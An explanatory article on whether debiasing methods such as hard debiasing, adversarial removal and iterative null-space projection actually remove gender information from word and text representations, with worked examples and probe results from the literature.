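# Does debiasing remove gender information or only hide it? Null-space projection and how to test it with probes

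## What it means to remove gender from a representation

Concept erasure alters the vectors that a language model computes so that an unwanted property, often gender or race, no longer shows in them while the rest of their content stays usable. People mostly call it debiasing when the property is social and the worry is unfair treatment. The practical motive comes from systems that sort people by their texts, such as job applications, loan requests and online profiles. These systems should not sort by gender, but they can do so even when gender is left out of the input. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) explain in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that other features of a text correlate with the protected attribute (the property to be removed), so a model can pick it up from them.

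Researchers have used "removed" to mean quite different things, so whether an erasure has worked depends on the definition.

### Representations, frozen encoders and probes

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. An algorithm computes these vectors solely from which words occur together in a large body of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) mainly uses an embedding made from Google News articles, which gives each of 3 million words and phrases a vector of 300 numbers. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", but also nearly the same vector as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

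Language models also produce vectors for whole texts. For BERT, an older, much-studied model, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses the final vector, of 768 numbers, for a marker at the start of the text. For three other models, it averages the vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives a vector of between 768 and 4,096 numbers. The word "representation" covers vectors for both words and whole texts.

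In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) write a classifying network as f(x) = W · enc(x). The encoder, enc, is everything up to the last layer and turns text into a representation. The last layer, W, turns that representation into a prediction, such as a person's profession. They then freeze the encoder, so its weights stay fixed during any training on its output, and insert an erasure map g after it, so the last layer receives g(enc(x)). Freezing also matters for measurement. If the encoder could change while a classifier was being trained on its output, the classifier might succeed because of that change rather than because of information the representations already held.

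Looking at a representation's 768 numbers does not show whether they encode gender. The standard test is a probe, a classifier trained on representations with known gender labels and scored on held-out ones. A fresh probe is trained from scratch after the erasure map is final.

Probes differ in the patterns they can use. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Its boundary between the classes is flat, which means a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Nonlinear classifiers can have curved or broken boundaries. Two that appear repeatedly in this literature are the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, and the support vector machine (SVM) with a radial-basis-function (RBF) kernel, which classifies a point by its closeness to certain training examples.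 Without such a kernel, an SVM is linear.

A probe's accuracy means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. If 53.7% of the people in a dataset are men, always answering "male" is right 53.7% of the time without using the vectors. Leakage is the amount by which the best probe's accuracy exceeds this baseline. An accuracy of 60% therefore indicates leakage on that dataset, but on a dataset split 63 to 37 it is worse than always guessing the majority gender.

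### The gender direction

The early work on debiasing did not start from probes. It started from geometry. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed that the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" defines a direction in the embedding, and that one can place any other word along it by projection, that is, by taking the dot product. With all vectors scaled to length one, the gender bias of a word w is

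bias(w) = w · (he − she),

in the form that Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, use. A large positive value means that the word leans towards "he", a large negative one that it leans towards "she". Single pairs are noisy ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb), so Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, among them mother–father and daughter–son, and computed the main axis along which the ten difference vectors vary. They call this unit vector g the gender direction.

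The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. US crowd workers judged how stereotyped each occupation is, to check whether the projections matched people's views. Their judgments correlated moderately with the projections, at 0.51.

Some words ought to have a gender component. "Queen" and "brother" are gendered by definition, and an embedding that lost this would be a worse embedding. The method therefore leaves such words their gender and works on the remaining, neutral ones. For each neutral word it subtracts the component along g and rescales what is left to length one:

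w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖.

Afterwards w_new · g is exactly zero. By the measure that defined the bias, the bias of every neutral word has vanished.

### Three claims, from weak to strong

A report of successful debiasing may mean only that one direction in a 300-dimensional space has been removed. Suppose each word has just two numbers, both positive for male-associated words and both negative for female-associated ones. If we set the first number to zero, anyone can still read the association from the second. Real embeddings behave like this on a larger scale. Ravfogel and colleagues report that gender in word vectors spans dozens to hundreds of mutually perpendicular directions. Gonen and Goldberg object that after debiasing, "nurse" no longer lies closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it still lies close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".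 In their view, the gender direction is a good indicator of the bias but only part of it.

A stronger claim requires specifying which classifiers can no longer predict the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg called an attribute "guarded" if one cannot train a classifier to predict it from the representation better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues made this precise by defining it relative to a family of classifiers. Given vectors x₁, …, x_m with labels z₁, …, z_m, the attribute is guarded with respect to a family H if no classifier in H predicts the labels from the vectors better than always guessing the majority class. If H is the family of all linear classifiers, the attribute is linearly guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), aims to achieve this by repeatedly training a linear classifier for the attribute and projecting out the direction that classifier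 used.

The definition applies to a dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender can be guarded across all the biographies in a collection while a classifier still recovers it within the nurses' biographies alone.

Linear guardedness also makes the projection onto he − she useless for telling the labels apart, though the projection need not be zero. Comparing that projection with a threshold is a linear classifier, so if no linear classifier beats the baseline, this one does not either.

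A representation can be linearly guarded and still contain gender information. Suppose each person's representation is a single number, with a third of people at −1, a third at 0 and a third at +1. Those at −1 and +1 are men and those at 0 are women, so the majority baseline is two thirds. A linear classifier on one number is a cut-off point, and any cut-off misclassifies at least one of the three groups, so accuracy never exceeds two thirds. Gender is therefore linearly guarded, yet the rule "female if the number is near zero" is right every time.

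Something similar happens with real vectors. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on word vectors, a linear SVM distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 49.3% accuracy, which is about chance. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 85.0% on the same vectors. They expected this, since INLP is designed to guard only against linear classifiers.

The strongest claim does not mention classifiers. It says that the representation X and the attribute Z are statistically independent: knowing the vector leaves the probabilities of the labels exactly where they were. In the language of information theory, the mutual information

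I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

is zero, where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | X) the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, build their definition of perfect erasure on this condition. They add that among all representations meeting it, the erased one should keep as much as possible of the original. Without that addition, replacing every vector by zeros would count as perfect.

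Independence implies guardedness against every family of classifiers. Let p be the share of the more common label. Under independence, the probability that a given vector belongs to a man equals the overall share of men for every vector. Any label a classifier outputs for that vector is therefore correct with probability at most p, so the classifier's overall accuracy is also at most p.

The converse is false, even if H contains every possible classifier. For example, if vectors fall into two equally large groups, one with 60% men and the other with 80%, then 70% are men overall. The best guess is "male" in both groups, so no classifier can beat the 70% baseline. Gender is therefore guarded against every classifier, yet the vectors still contain about 0.035 bits of information about it. This is possible because information improves accuracy only if it changes the best guess. It can't happen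 when the two labels are equally common, which is one reason to balance the test data. Another option is to look at probabilities as well as accuracy.

When a linear probe performs at the baseline, the result supports a claim about linear classifiers but not about nonlinear ones. Nonlinear classifiers can also differ from one another. An MLP recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy, but Ravfogel and colleagues note that an RBF-kernel SVM did no better than chance on the same vectors.

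Under the definition, no classifier in the family can succeed, but a failed probe shows only that the experimenter did not find one that does. In one trial by Akbari and colleagues, MLP probes stayed at chance on erased vectors while an RBF-kernel SVM reached about 80%. After they reduced the number of dimensions, new MLP probes did about as well as the SVM. They attributed the earlier failure to difficulty in training, since the information had been there all along.

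If even one classifier reliably beats the baseline on held-out data in a sound set-up, this refutes independence, as well as guardedness for every family that contains that classifier. Probes can therefore disprove independence easily, but they can't easily establish it. Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues both aim at independence more directly by minimising HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only under independence.

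### The data behind the tests

Most of the evidence on erasure comes from a handful of datasets, and their labels limit what any result can mean.

For words, Ravfogel and colleagues use GloVe, another widely used embedding, limited to its 150,000 most common words. They label the 7,500 words with the largest projection towards "he" as male-biased, the 7,500 with the largest projection towards "she" as female-biased, and 7,500 words with almost no projection as neutral. The label therefore reflects a word's stereotypical association, not a person's gender. Before erasure, a linear classifier separates the male-biased from the female-biased words perfectly, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the labels themselves come from projecting the same vectors onto the gender direction.

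*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) is the main dataset for texts about people. It contains 397,340 short English biographies, collected from a public archive of web pages by searching for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. There are 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The task is to predict the occupation from the text after the opening sentence. The gender label comes from the pronouns. In the version that Akbari and colleagues describe, 53.7% of the biographies are about men, so this is the majority baseline for gender probes. Professors make up about 30%, which is the corresponding baseline for utility, or how accurately occupation can still be predicted from the erased vectors.

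Researchers test the same erasure methods on DIAL, a collection of tweets in which the protected attribute is race. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, started from 59.2 million tweets with location data, looked up the racial make-up of the census area each came from, and fitted a statistical model that combines this with the tweet's wording. They call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for the tweet author's demographics, and stress that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African-American.

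Elazar and Goldberg kept only the tweets with a confidence above 80% and used the two dialect labels, African-American English and Standard American English, as proxies for Black and white authors. They describe the resulting dataset as an extreme case because the language predicts the label so well. The dataset has two tasks, predicting sentiment (DIAL-Sentiment) and predicting whether the tweet mentions another user (DIAL-Mention). In the versions that Akbari and colleagues use, the majority baseline for race is 63.07% on DIAL-Sentiment and 50% on DIAL-Mention.

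These studies all treat gender as binary. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification which "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Elazar and Goldberg also use a set of 436 Twitter users whom annotators had labeled by gender from their names and photographs, excluding unclear cases. An erasure map that passes every test on such data has removed whatever predicts a pronoun, an annotator's judgment or a word's lean towards "he" or "she", but any wider claim about gender needs other evidence.

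## Early evidence that debiased vectors still carried gender

Two studies found that a newly trained classifier could still recover a protected attribute from representations that had passed the debiasing method's own test. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied encoders trained to hide the race, gender or age of people who write tweets, and Gonen and Goldberg (2019) studied word embeddings that others had debiased. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, corrected Elazar and Goldberg's result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019).

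### A training adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder is a small recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs a vector of 300 numbers. Two classifiers, each an MLP with one hidden layer, take this vector as input. One predicts the label for the main task, such as whether the tweet is positive or negative. The other, the training adversary, predicts the protected attribute.

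All three parts train together. Between the encoder and the adversary sits a gradient-reversal layer, which passes the vector forward unchanged. When the training algorithm works backwards to compute how each weight should change, this layer multiplies the adversary's part of the signal by −λ. If L_y is the error on the main task, L_z the adversary's error and η the step size, one training step makes these changes:

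adversary: θ_adv ← θ_adv − η ∂L_z/∂θ_adv

encoder: θ_enc ← θ_enc − η (∂L_y/∂θ_enc − λ ∂L_z/∂θ_enc)

The adversary learns to predict the attribute, while the encoder learns to do the main task and make the attribute harder for the adversary to predict. A larger λ gives more weight to making that prediction harder.

The datasets were balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there for the rest of training. It was natural to read this as removal, since the adversary has the true labels and is trained only to predict them. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017) gave this reading some theoretical support. It describes the set-up as a game between encoder, adversary and main classifier, and analyses its equilibrium, the point where no player can improve by changing alone. If training reaches that point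 with the adversary at chance, no other classifier of the same design can do better on that encoder. Elazar and Goldberg mention that Li, Baldwin and Cohn's 2018 work on private text representations reported the adversary's accuracy without training a separate classifier to check it.

In practice, training may never reach the equilibrium, because the encoder changes at every step and the adversary is always slightly out of date. *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (2018) shows this for a network that makes predictions about physical scenes. After 120 epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training, the experimenters froze the main network and continued training only the adversary. Its accuracy rose to the level it reaches on a network trained without an adversary. They concluded that the information had been there throughout, and that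 the constant shifting of the representation had made it hard to use.

Elazar and Goldberg ran a similar test. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, their adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, and this classifier reached 56.0%. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets, so the gap can't come from a stronger classifier or easier data. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

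| Attribute (main task) | Network trained to predict the attribute | Fresh classifier, encoder trained without adversary | Fresh classifier, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (sentiment) | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race (mention) | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender (mention) | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age (mention) | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, the adversary's accuracy was about 50%, but adversarial training lowered the newly trained classifier's accuracy by only 1.6 points. Most of the gender information that a classifier could use before adversarial training was still usable afterward, although anyone who looked only at the adversary's accuracy would have concluded that it was all gone.

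The encoder and adversary did not remove all the targeted information even from the tweets they were trained on, so overfitting alone cannot explain their failure on new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where they still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy.

Stronger adversaries reduced leakage, but not reliably. Using five adversaries at once lowered it to 54.8% for race and 54.1% for gender, the lowest figures for either. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Widening a single adversary from 300 to 8,000 hidden units lowered gender leakage to 55.4% but raised age leakage to 59.8%, slightly more than without any adversary. Part of the leakage seems to come from rare words. Tweets whose race label ten newly trained classifiers agreed on tended to contain rarer words than tweets that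 split the classifiers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appear too rarely in training to lose their association with a group.

Studies keep finding that a freshly trained classifier can recover information that the adversary does not. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions gradually lost their correlation with the unwanted attributes during training, but a separate logistic regression, a linear classifier, still recovered considerable signal about those attributes afterwards.

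### Whether the signal carries over to new people

The gender and age data come from only 436 Twitter users, with up to a thousand tweets each. If one person's tweets appear in both the training and the test data, a classifier can succeed by learning that person's usual topics, which may have nothing to do with gender. Barrett and colleagues point out that the original splits were random subsamples of a single collection, which tends to make classifiers look better than they are. Phrases like "as a mother" indicate gender in almost any text, but other features do so only within one collection, or by coincidence in a finite sample.

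They reran the original code and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They also applied the trained classifiers, without retraining, to tweets from other sources and to other kinds of text. After adversarial training, the accuracies for gender were:

| Test data | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|
| Held-out authors, same collection | 53.74% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | 52.57% |
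| Another Twitter collection | 50.74% |
| Blogs | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 49.28% |
| Other social media | 48.34% |

The encoder trained without an adversary did little better. Gender accuracy was 56.79% on the held-out authors and between 50.3% and 51.6% on the other five sets, so even without an adversary the encoder probably held little general gender information. People had trouble too. Barrett and colleagues showed 28 volunteers ten of the tweets that the classifiers had labelled most confidently, and the volunteers' ratings did not differ significantly between men's and women's tweets.

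The main finding of 2018, that adversarial training can fail to remove bias, still holds. The adversary scored at chance even though it had the same opportunity as the fresh classifier to use whatever signal was there, whether gender or the habits of particular authors. Barrett and colleagues themselves call their results "orthogonal" to this finding. But the 58.5% can no longer be read as leakage of gender in general, because most of that signal seems to be specific to one sample of a few hundred people.

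They did not test race, for which the evidence was already better. The race tweets come from a collection with 2.8 million users, so probably few authors appear on both sides of a split, and the signal persisted on 166,000 unseen tweets. But those tweets came from the same collection, whose race labels partly depend on the words in the tweets.

However, a classifier trained on tweets may fail on blogs because gender shows up differently there, even if the blog vectors contain plenty of gender information. Testing this would require training a new classifier on the blog vectors. Age was also an exception to the pattern, as it remained predictable from blogs at 55.12% after adversarial training.

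### Two ways to debias a word embedding

Gonen and Goldberg studied single words, where the question of authors does not arise. They tested two embeddings that other researchers had already debiased.

Hard-Debiased is the Google News embedding after the full procedure of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which has two steps. The first subtracts the gender direction from neutral words. To decide which words were neutral, the researchers picked 218 gender-specific words with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a linear SVM to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases. They treated everything else as neutral. The second step, called equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It replaces the parts of the two vectors that lie outside the gender direction with their average, then gives the two words equal and opposite components along that direction.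 A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally far from both.

The debiasing worked well by the measures of the time. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The original embedding completes "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the debiased one completes it with "physician".

GN-GloVe, from Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, is a new embedding trained from scratch. The idea is to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

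J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E.

J_G is the usual GloVe objective. J_D pushes the last numbers of male words such as "waiter" away from those of female words such as "waitress". J_E works on the rest of the vector, w⁽ᵃ⁾, and penalises every neutral word for its component along a gender direction v_g:

J_E = Σ (v_g · w⁽ᵃ⁾)².

The training program re-estimates v_g from word pairs at the start of each epoch. J_E is only a penalty, so it does not force the component to zero. Zhao and colleagues report that the average projection of occupation words onto the he–she direction is 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.019 after hard debiasing of the same vectors, and 0.052 in GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe thus keeps about two thirds of the bias even by the measure it was trained to reduce, so strong gender traces are less surprising in GN-GloVe than in Hard-Debiased.

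### What the debiased embeddings still contained

Gonen and Goldberg took the frequent words in each embedding, excluding those its creators had listed as gendered. They labeled each remaining word male or female according to its projection onto the gender direction before debiasing. They then tested whether the debiased vectors still reflected these labels.

For the clustering test, they ran k-means, which groups vectors by closeness without using labels, on the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words. The two resulting groups still largely matched the male and female labels. Next they trained an RBF-kernel SVM on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the remaining 4,000. For a third test, they measured each word's bias as the percentage of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours and correlated this with the word's original projection. They repeated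 the neighbour test on a list of professions.

| Test | Google News, original | Hard-Debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| SVM accuracy on 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbours and original bias (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

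The clustering result shows that Hard-Debiased vectors are not even linearly guarded for gender on the 1,000 words tested. K-means with two groups assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the groups is flat. A linear classifier with that boundary would label 92.5% of the words correctly. By contrast, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a failed erasure in chest X-ray models where nonlinear probes recover demographic information that linear probes miss.

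The last test was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether one set of words is more closely associated than another with, for example, male rather than female names. It also measures how often randomly regrouping the words would produce as large a difference. Gonen and Goldberg used first names such as "Amy" and "Greg" because the debiasing methods handle words like "girl" and "brother" well. In both embeddings, female names remained associated with family and male names with career. The associations with arts versus mathematics and arts versus science also remained significant, though the science result for Hard-Debiased was only just significant (p = 0.0467).

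Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that WEAT can report bias in neutral words if the male and female words differ in frequency. They also made "door" come out as significantly more male than "curtain", or more female, just by changing the gendered words used for comparison. Their demonstration used one word per set and Gonen and Goldberg used eight, so it doesn't refute Gonen and Goldberg's result, but the p-values deserve less trust than the figures in the table.

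### Why removing one direction changes so little

Take two words with vectors w and v of length one. Their similarity is the dot product, which splits into a part along the gender direction g and a part outside it:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥.

Debiasing deletes the first part and rescales the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that occupation words in the Google News embedding have an average absolute component of 0.08 along g. For two such words that lean the same way, the deleted part is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If their similarity was 0.5, it becomes (0.5 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064), or about 0.497, so "nurse" can lose its whole gender component and keep nearly all its neighbours.

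Some pairs change far more, such as "softball" and "receptionist", whose similarity falls by 67% once the gender direction is removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues call such associations between neutral words indirect bias, and they saw some improvement after debiasing. "Receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations furthest toward softball on a softball–football axis, though "bookkeeper" still was. Gonen and Goldberg credit Bolukbasi and colleagues with noticing the phenomenon but object that they never measured how widespread it was before and after debiasing.

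Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, using projection to remove all the differences between the words in a set of pairs is equivalent to training on a corpus that is unbiased with respect to those pairs. The proof covers only the pairs in the set. The difference between "policeman" and "policewoman" may not be the same as that between "man" and "woman", so it may remain after the latter is removed. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for Gonen and Goldberg's clusters.

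Hard debiasing subtracts a straight direction, so it could miss gender information that lies along a curve. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, built a nonlinear version and tried it with five kernels. It did no better than the linear version on association tests, professions or indirect bias. They conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias. Their comparison suggests that using a nonlinear subspace doesn't solve the problem, but both methods were built from the same few word pairs, so they may miss the same information.

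### Gender, or meaning that goes with it?

The labels in the clustering and SVM tests come from the same gender direction that debiasing removes. The tests can still show whether information was removed, because if a classifier can predict from the new vectors where a word used to lie on that direction, information about that position has survived. It is less clear that this information is about gender.

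The words give reason for doubt. Among the most female-biased in the Google News embedding are "petite", "bra", "breastfeeding", "sew" and "diets", while the most male-biased include "rookie", "training_camp", "teammates" and "knee_surgery". A classifier could separate many of these words by distinguishing sport from clothing and motherhood. Any useful embedding has to group sports terms together, whether or not they are associated with men. "Breastfeeding" was treated as neutral only because it was missing from the list of gendered words, and its association with women is hardly a stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already warned that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender.

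The two explanations can be separated by changing gender in the training text while leaving the topics alone. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) did this with a news corpus and with Wikipedia in *It's All in the Name*. In a random half of the documents, they swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and first names, using 2,500 male and 2,500 female names paired by frequency and by how strongly each indicates gender. They then trained new embeddings and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests on the words that had been most biased without the swaps. If the clusters reflected only topics, they should have survived, because the swaps don't change what an article is about.

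The clusters partly dissolved, with cluster purity, a score for how well they match the labels, falling by 58% on the news corpus and 39% on Wikipedia. A version of hard debiasing that used the same names reduced purity by only 11% and 1%. Much of the clustering must therefore come from gendered words and names in the surrounding text, and projection had left nearly all of that clustering in place. Names also seem to matter in newer models. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024), which applies the clustering test to vectors that depend on a word's context, found that masking stereotypical names worked slightly better than deleting gendered words.

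Yet after the swaps on Wikipedia, an SVM still predicted the old labels with 88.9% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from gender information the swaps missed, since words like "uterus" have no male counterpart, but much of it probably comes from topic. Hall Maudslay and colleagues doubt that all of the remaining signal should be removed, because "engineer" and "car" may both be associated with men while the link between them might have little to do with gender bias. Ravfogel and colleagues later used the same kinds of test on INLP, where correlated content can also be mistaken for gender information that the method failed to remove.

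Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry applies whether the vectors encode gender itself or only interests that correlate with it. They think discrimination is more likely to come from links among implicitly gendered words than from a word's closeness to "he" or "she". If an employer's past decisions favoured men, a classifier trained on those résumés can learn to score typically male hobbies higher than typically female ones, such as softball, without using the gender direction.

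## Null-space projection, step by step

Hard debiasing removes a direction defined in advance by word pairs such as "he" and "she". Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead learns its directions from labelled vectors. It trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction that the classifier uses, and then repeats both steps with a new classifier.

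### One projection by hand

In symbols, a linear classifier for gender answers "male" for a representation x if w · x + b is positive and "female" otherwise, where the vector w holds the weights and b is a constant. Only the direction of w matters for what follows, so let w have length one. The null space of w is the set of all vectors whose dot product with w is zero, which means everything perpendicular to w. To move x into the null space, subtract its component along w:

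Px = x − (w · x) w, or as a matrix, P = I − wwᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and wwᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢwⱼ.

Take w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 1). The component of x along w is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, so

Px = (2, 1, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 1).

The dot product of w with the new vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third number has not changed because its weight in w is 0. Every projected vector gets the same score, b, so the classifier gives them all the same answer.

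INLP applies P to every vector, while hard debiasing exempts words like "queen". With more than two classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class, and the null space contains only the vectors perpendicular to all of them. A round with three classes can therefore remove up to three directions.

### Repeating the step

Disabling one classifier doesn't stop anyone from training another, because the remaining directions may also predict the attribute. The full procedure is:

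1. Start with P = I and the original vectors.
2. Train a linear classifier for the attribute on the current vectors.
3. Compute the projection Pᵢ onto the null space of this classifier.
4. Apply Pᵢ to the current vectors and replace P with PᵢP.
5. Go back to step 2, until n rounds are complete or the new classifier does no better than the majority baseline.

The result is a single matrix P. The classifiers have done their work, and erasing gender from a new vector takes one multiplication.

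A second projection can partly undo the first. If w₂ is not perpendicular to w₁, subtracting a multiple of w₂ puts back some of the component along w₁. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this does not happen for a binary attribute if the classifier has a convex loss and is trained by stochastic gradient descent starting from zero. Logistic regression and linear SVMs both have convex losses. Under these conditions, each training step adds a multiple of some training vector to w₂. The first projection has already made all the training vectors perpendicular to w₁, so w₂, which is a sum of their multiples, is also perpendicular to w₁.

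The other properties follow by multiplying out:

P₂P₁ = (I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ.

The remaining term contains w₂ · w₁ and vanishes. The two projections can therefore be applied in either order, and their product is itself a projection because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Its output is perpendicular to both weight vectors, so both classifiers stay disabled. The same holds for any number of rounds. With a binary attribute, each round lowers the rank, the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary, by at most one, so vectors of rank 300 still have a rank of at least 265 after 35 rounds.

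The proofs also cover the damage to everything else. For any two vectors x and x′, one round changes the squared distance between them as follows:

‖Px − Px′‖² = ‖x − x′‖² − (w · x − w · x′)².

The projection moves two words closer together only if their components along w differ; otherwise, the distance between them stays the same. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the projection affects only the parts of the vectors that encode the protected attribute. This is true only if w encodes nothing else, but a classifier uses whatever helps it predict the label. If male-biased words are often about sport, w will probably have a sport component, and projecting it out removes some information about sport too. Each round subtracts another component, so many rounds can remove more of this other information.

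Rounding errors also add up when a computer multiplies dozens of projection matrices. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues add the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, compute the null space of the sum, and project the original vectors onto it. This gives the right space because

xᵀ(Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ)x = Σ (wᵢ · x)²,

which is zero only if x is perpendicular to every wᵢ. The result is a valid projection even if the conditions of the proof fail, for example because training started from random weights.

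### How many rounds, and on whose vectors

The user chooses n, the number of rounds. Too few rounds leave some linear information about the attribute, and too many make the representations less useful. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds for word vectors and between 100 and 300 for biographies, depending on the type of representation. They call their choice for an experiment on tweets "somehow arbitrary". In that experiment, accuracy on the main task barely fell during the first 180 rounds and then dropped faster.

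The user also has to choose which vectors to train the classifiers on. Gender can still be predictable within a profession even when a classifier can't predict it across the whole dataset. For this reason, in each round of their biography experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues picked a profession at random and trained the gender classifier only on people in that profession. The method still produces one matrix for everyone, but each round targets gender differences within a profession.

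Guarding gender within each profession can conflict with guarding it overall. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this for a two-valued task label and a two-valued attribute. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. Suppose also that an erasure map gives female and male nurses the same average vector, m₁, and female and male surgeons the same average vector, m₂. The women's overall average is then 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₂ and the men's is 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₂. These differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₂), so a linear classifier can predict gender across the whole dataset because profession predicts it. The difference disappears only if m₁ = m₂, but then nurses and surgeons have the same average vector, and a linear classifier needs those averages to differ to tell the two professions apart.

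He and colleagues also observed the opposite problem. For 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, they treated one attribute as the task and linearly erased the other across the whole dataset. In all four image models they tested, the erased attribute remained detectable among photographs with the same task label. Anyone claiming success therefore has to say which of the two goals they mean. After the within-profession version of INLP, a gender probe may beat the baseline on the full dataset even though the method worked as intended.

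### Why one round may not suffice

Deleting the best classifier's direction can leave some linear information behind, and a two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose there are equally many men's and women's vectors, and the men's have mean (1, 1) and the women's (−1, −1). Both groups are normally distributed with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, and the two coordinates are independent within each group.

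The best linear classifier weights each number by the difference of means divided by the variance. The first number is less noisy, so it gets four times the weight of the second. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(√5/2), or 86.8%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Removing the direction (4, 1) leaves only each vector's position along the perpendicular direction (−1, 4). Men average −1 + 4 = 3 on this scale and women average −3, each with a standard deviation of √(1 + 16 × 4), about 8.06. A cut-off at zero identifies gender correctly with probability Φ(3/8.06), or 64.5%.

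If we instead remove the difference of means, (1, 1), from the original vectors, only the position along (1, −1) remains. Both groups average zero along that direction and have the same spread.

| Direction removed | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.8% |
| Best classifier's direction, (4, 1) | 64.5% |
| Difference of means, (1, 1) | 50% |

A second round of INLP would also reach 50%, but only by removing the one remaining dimension, which would turn every vector into zeros.

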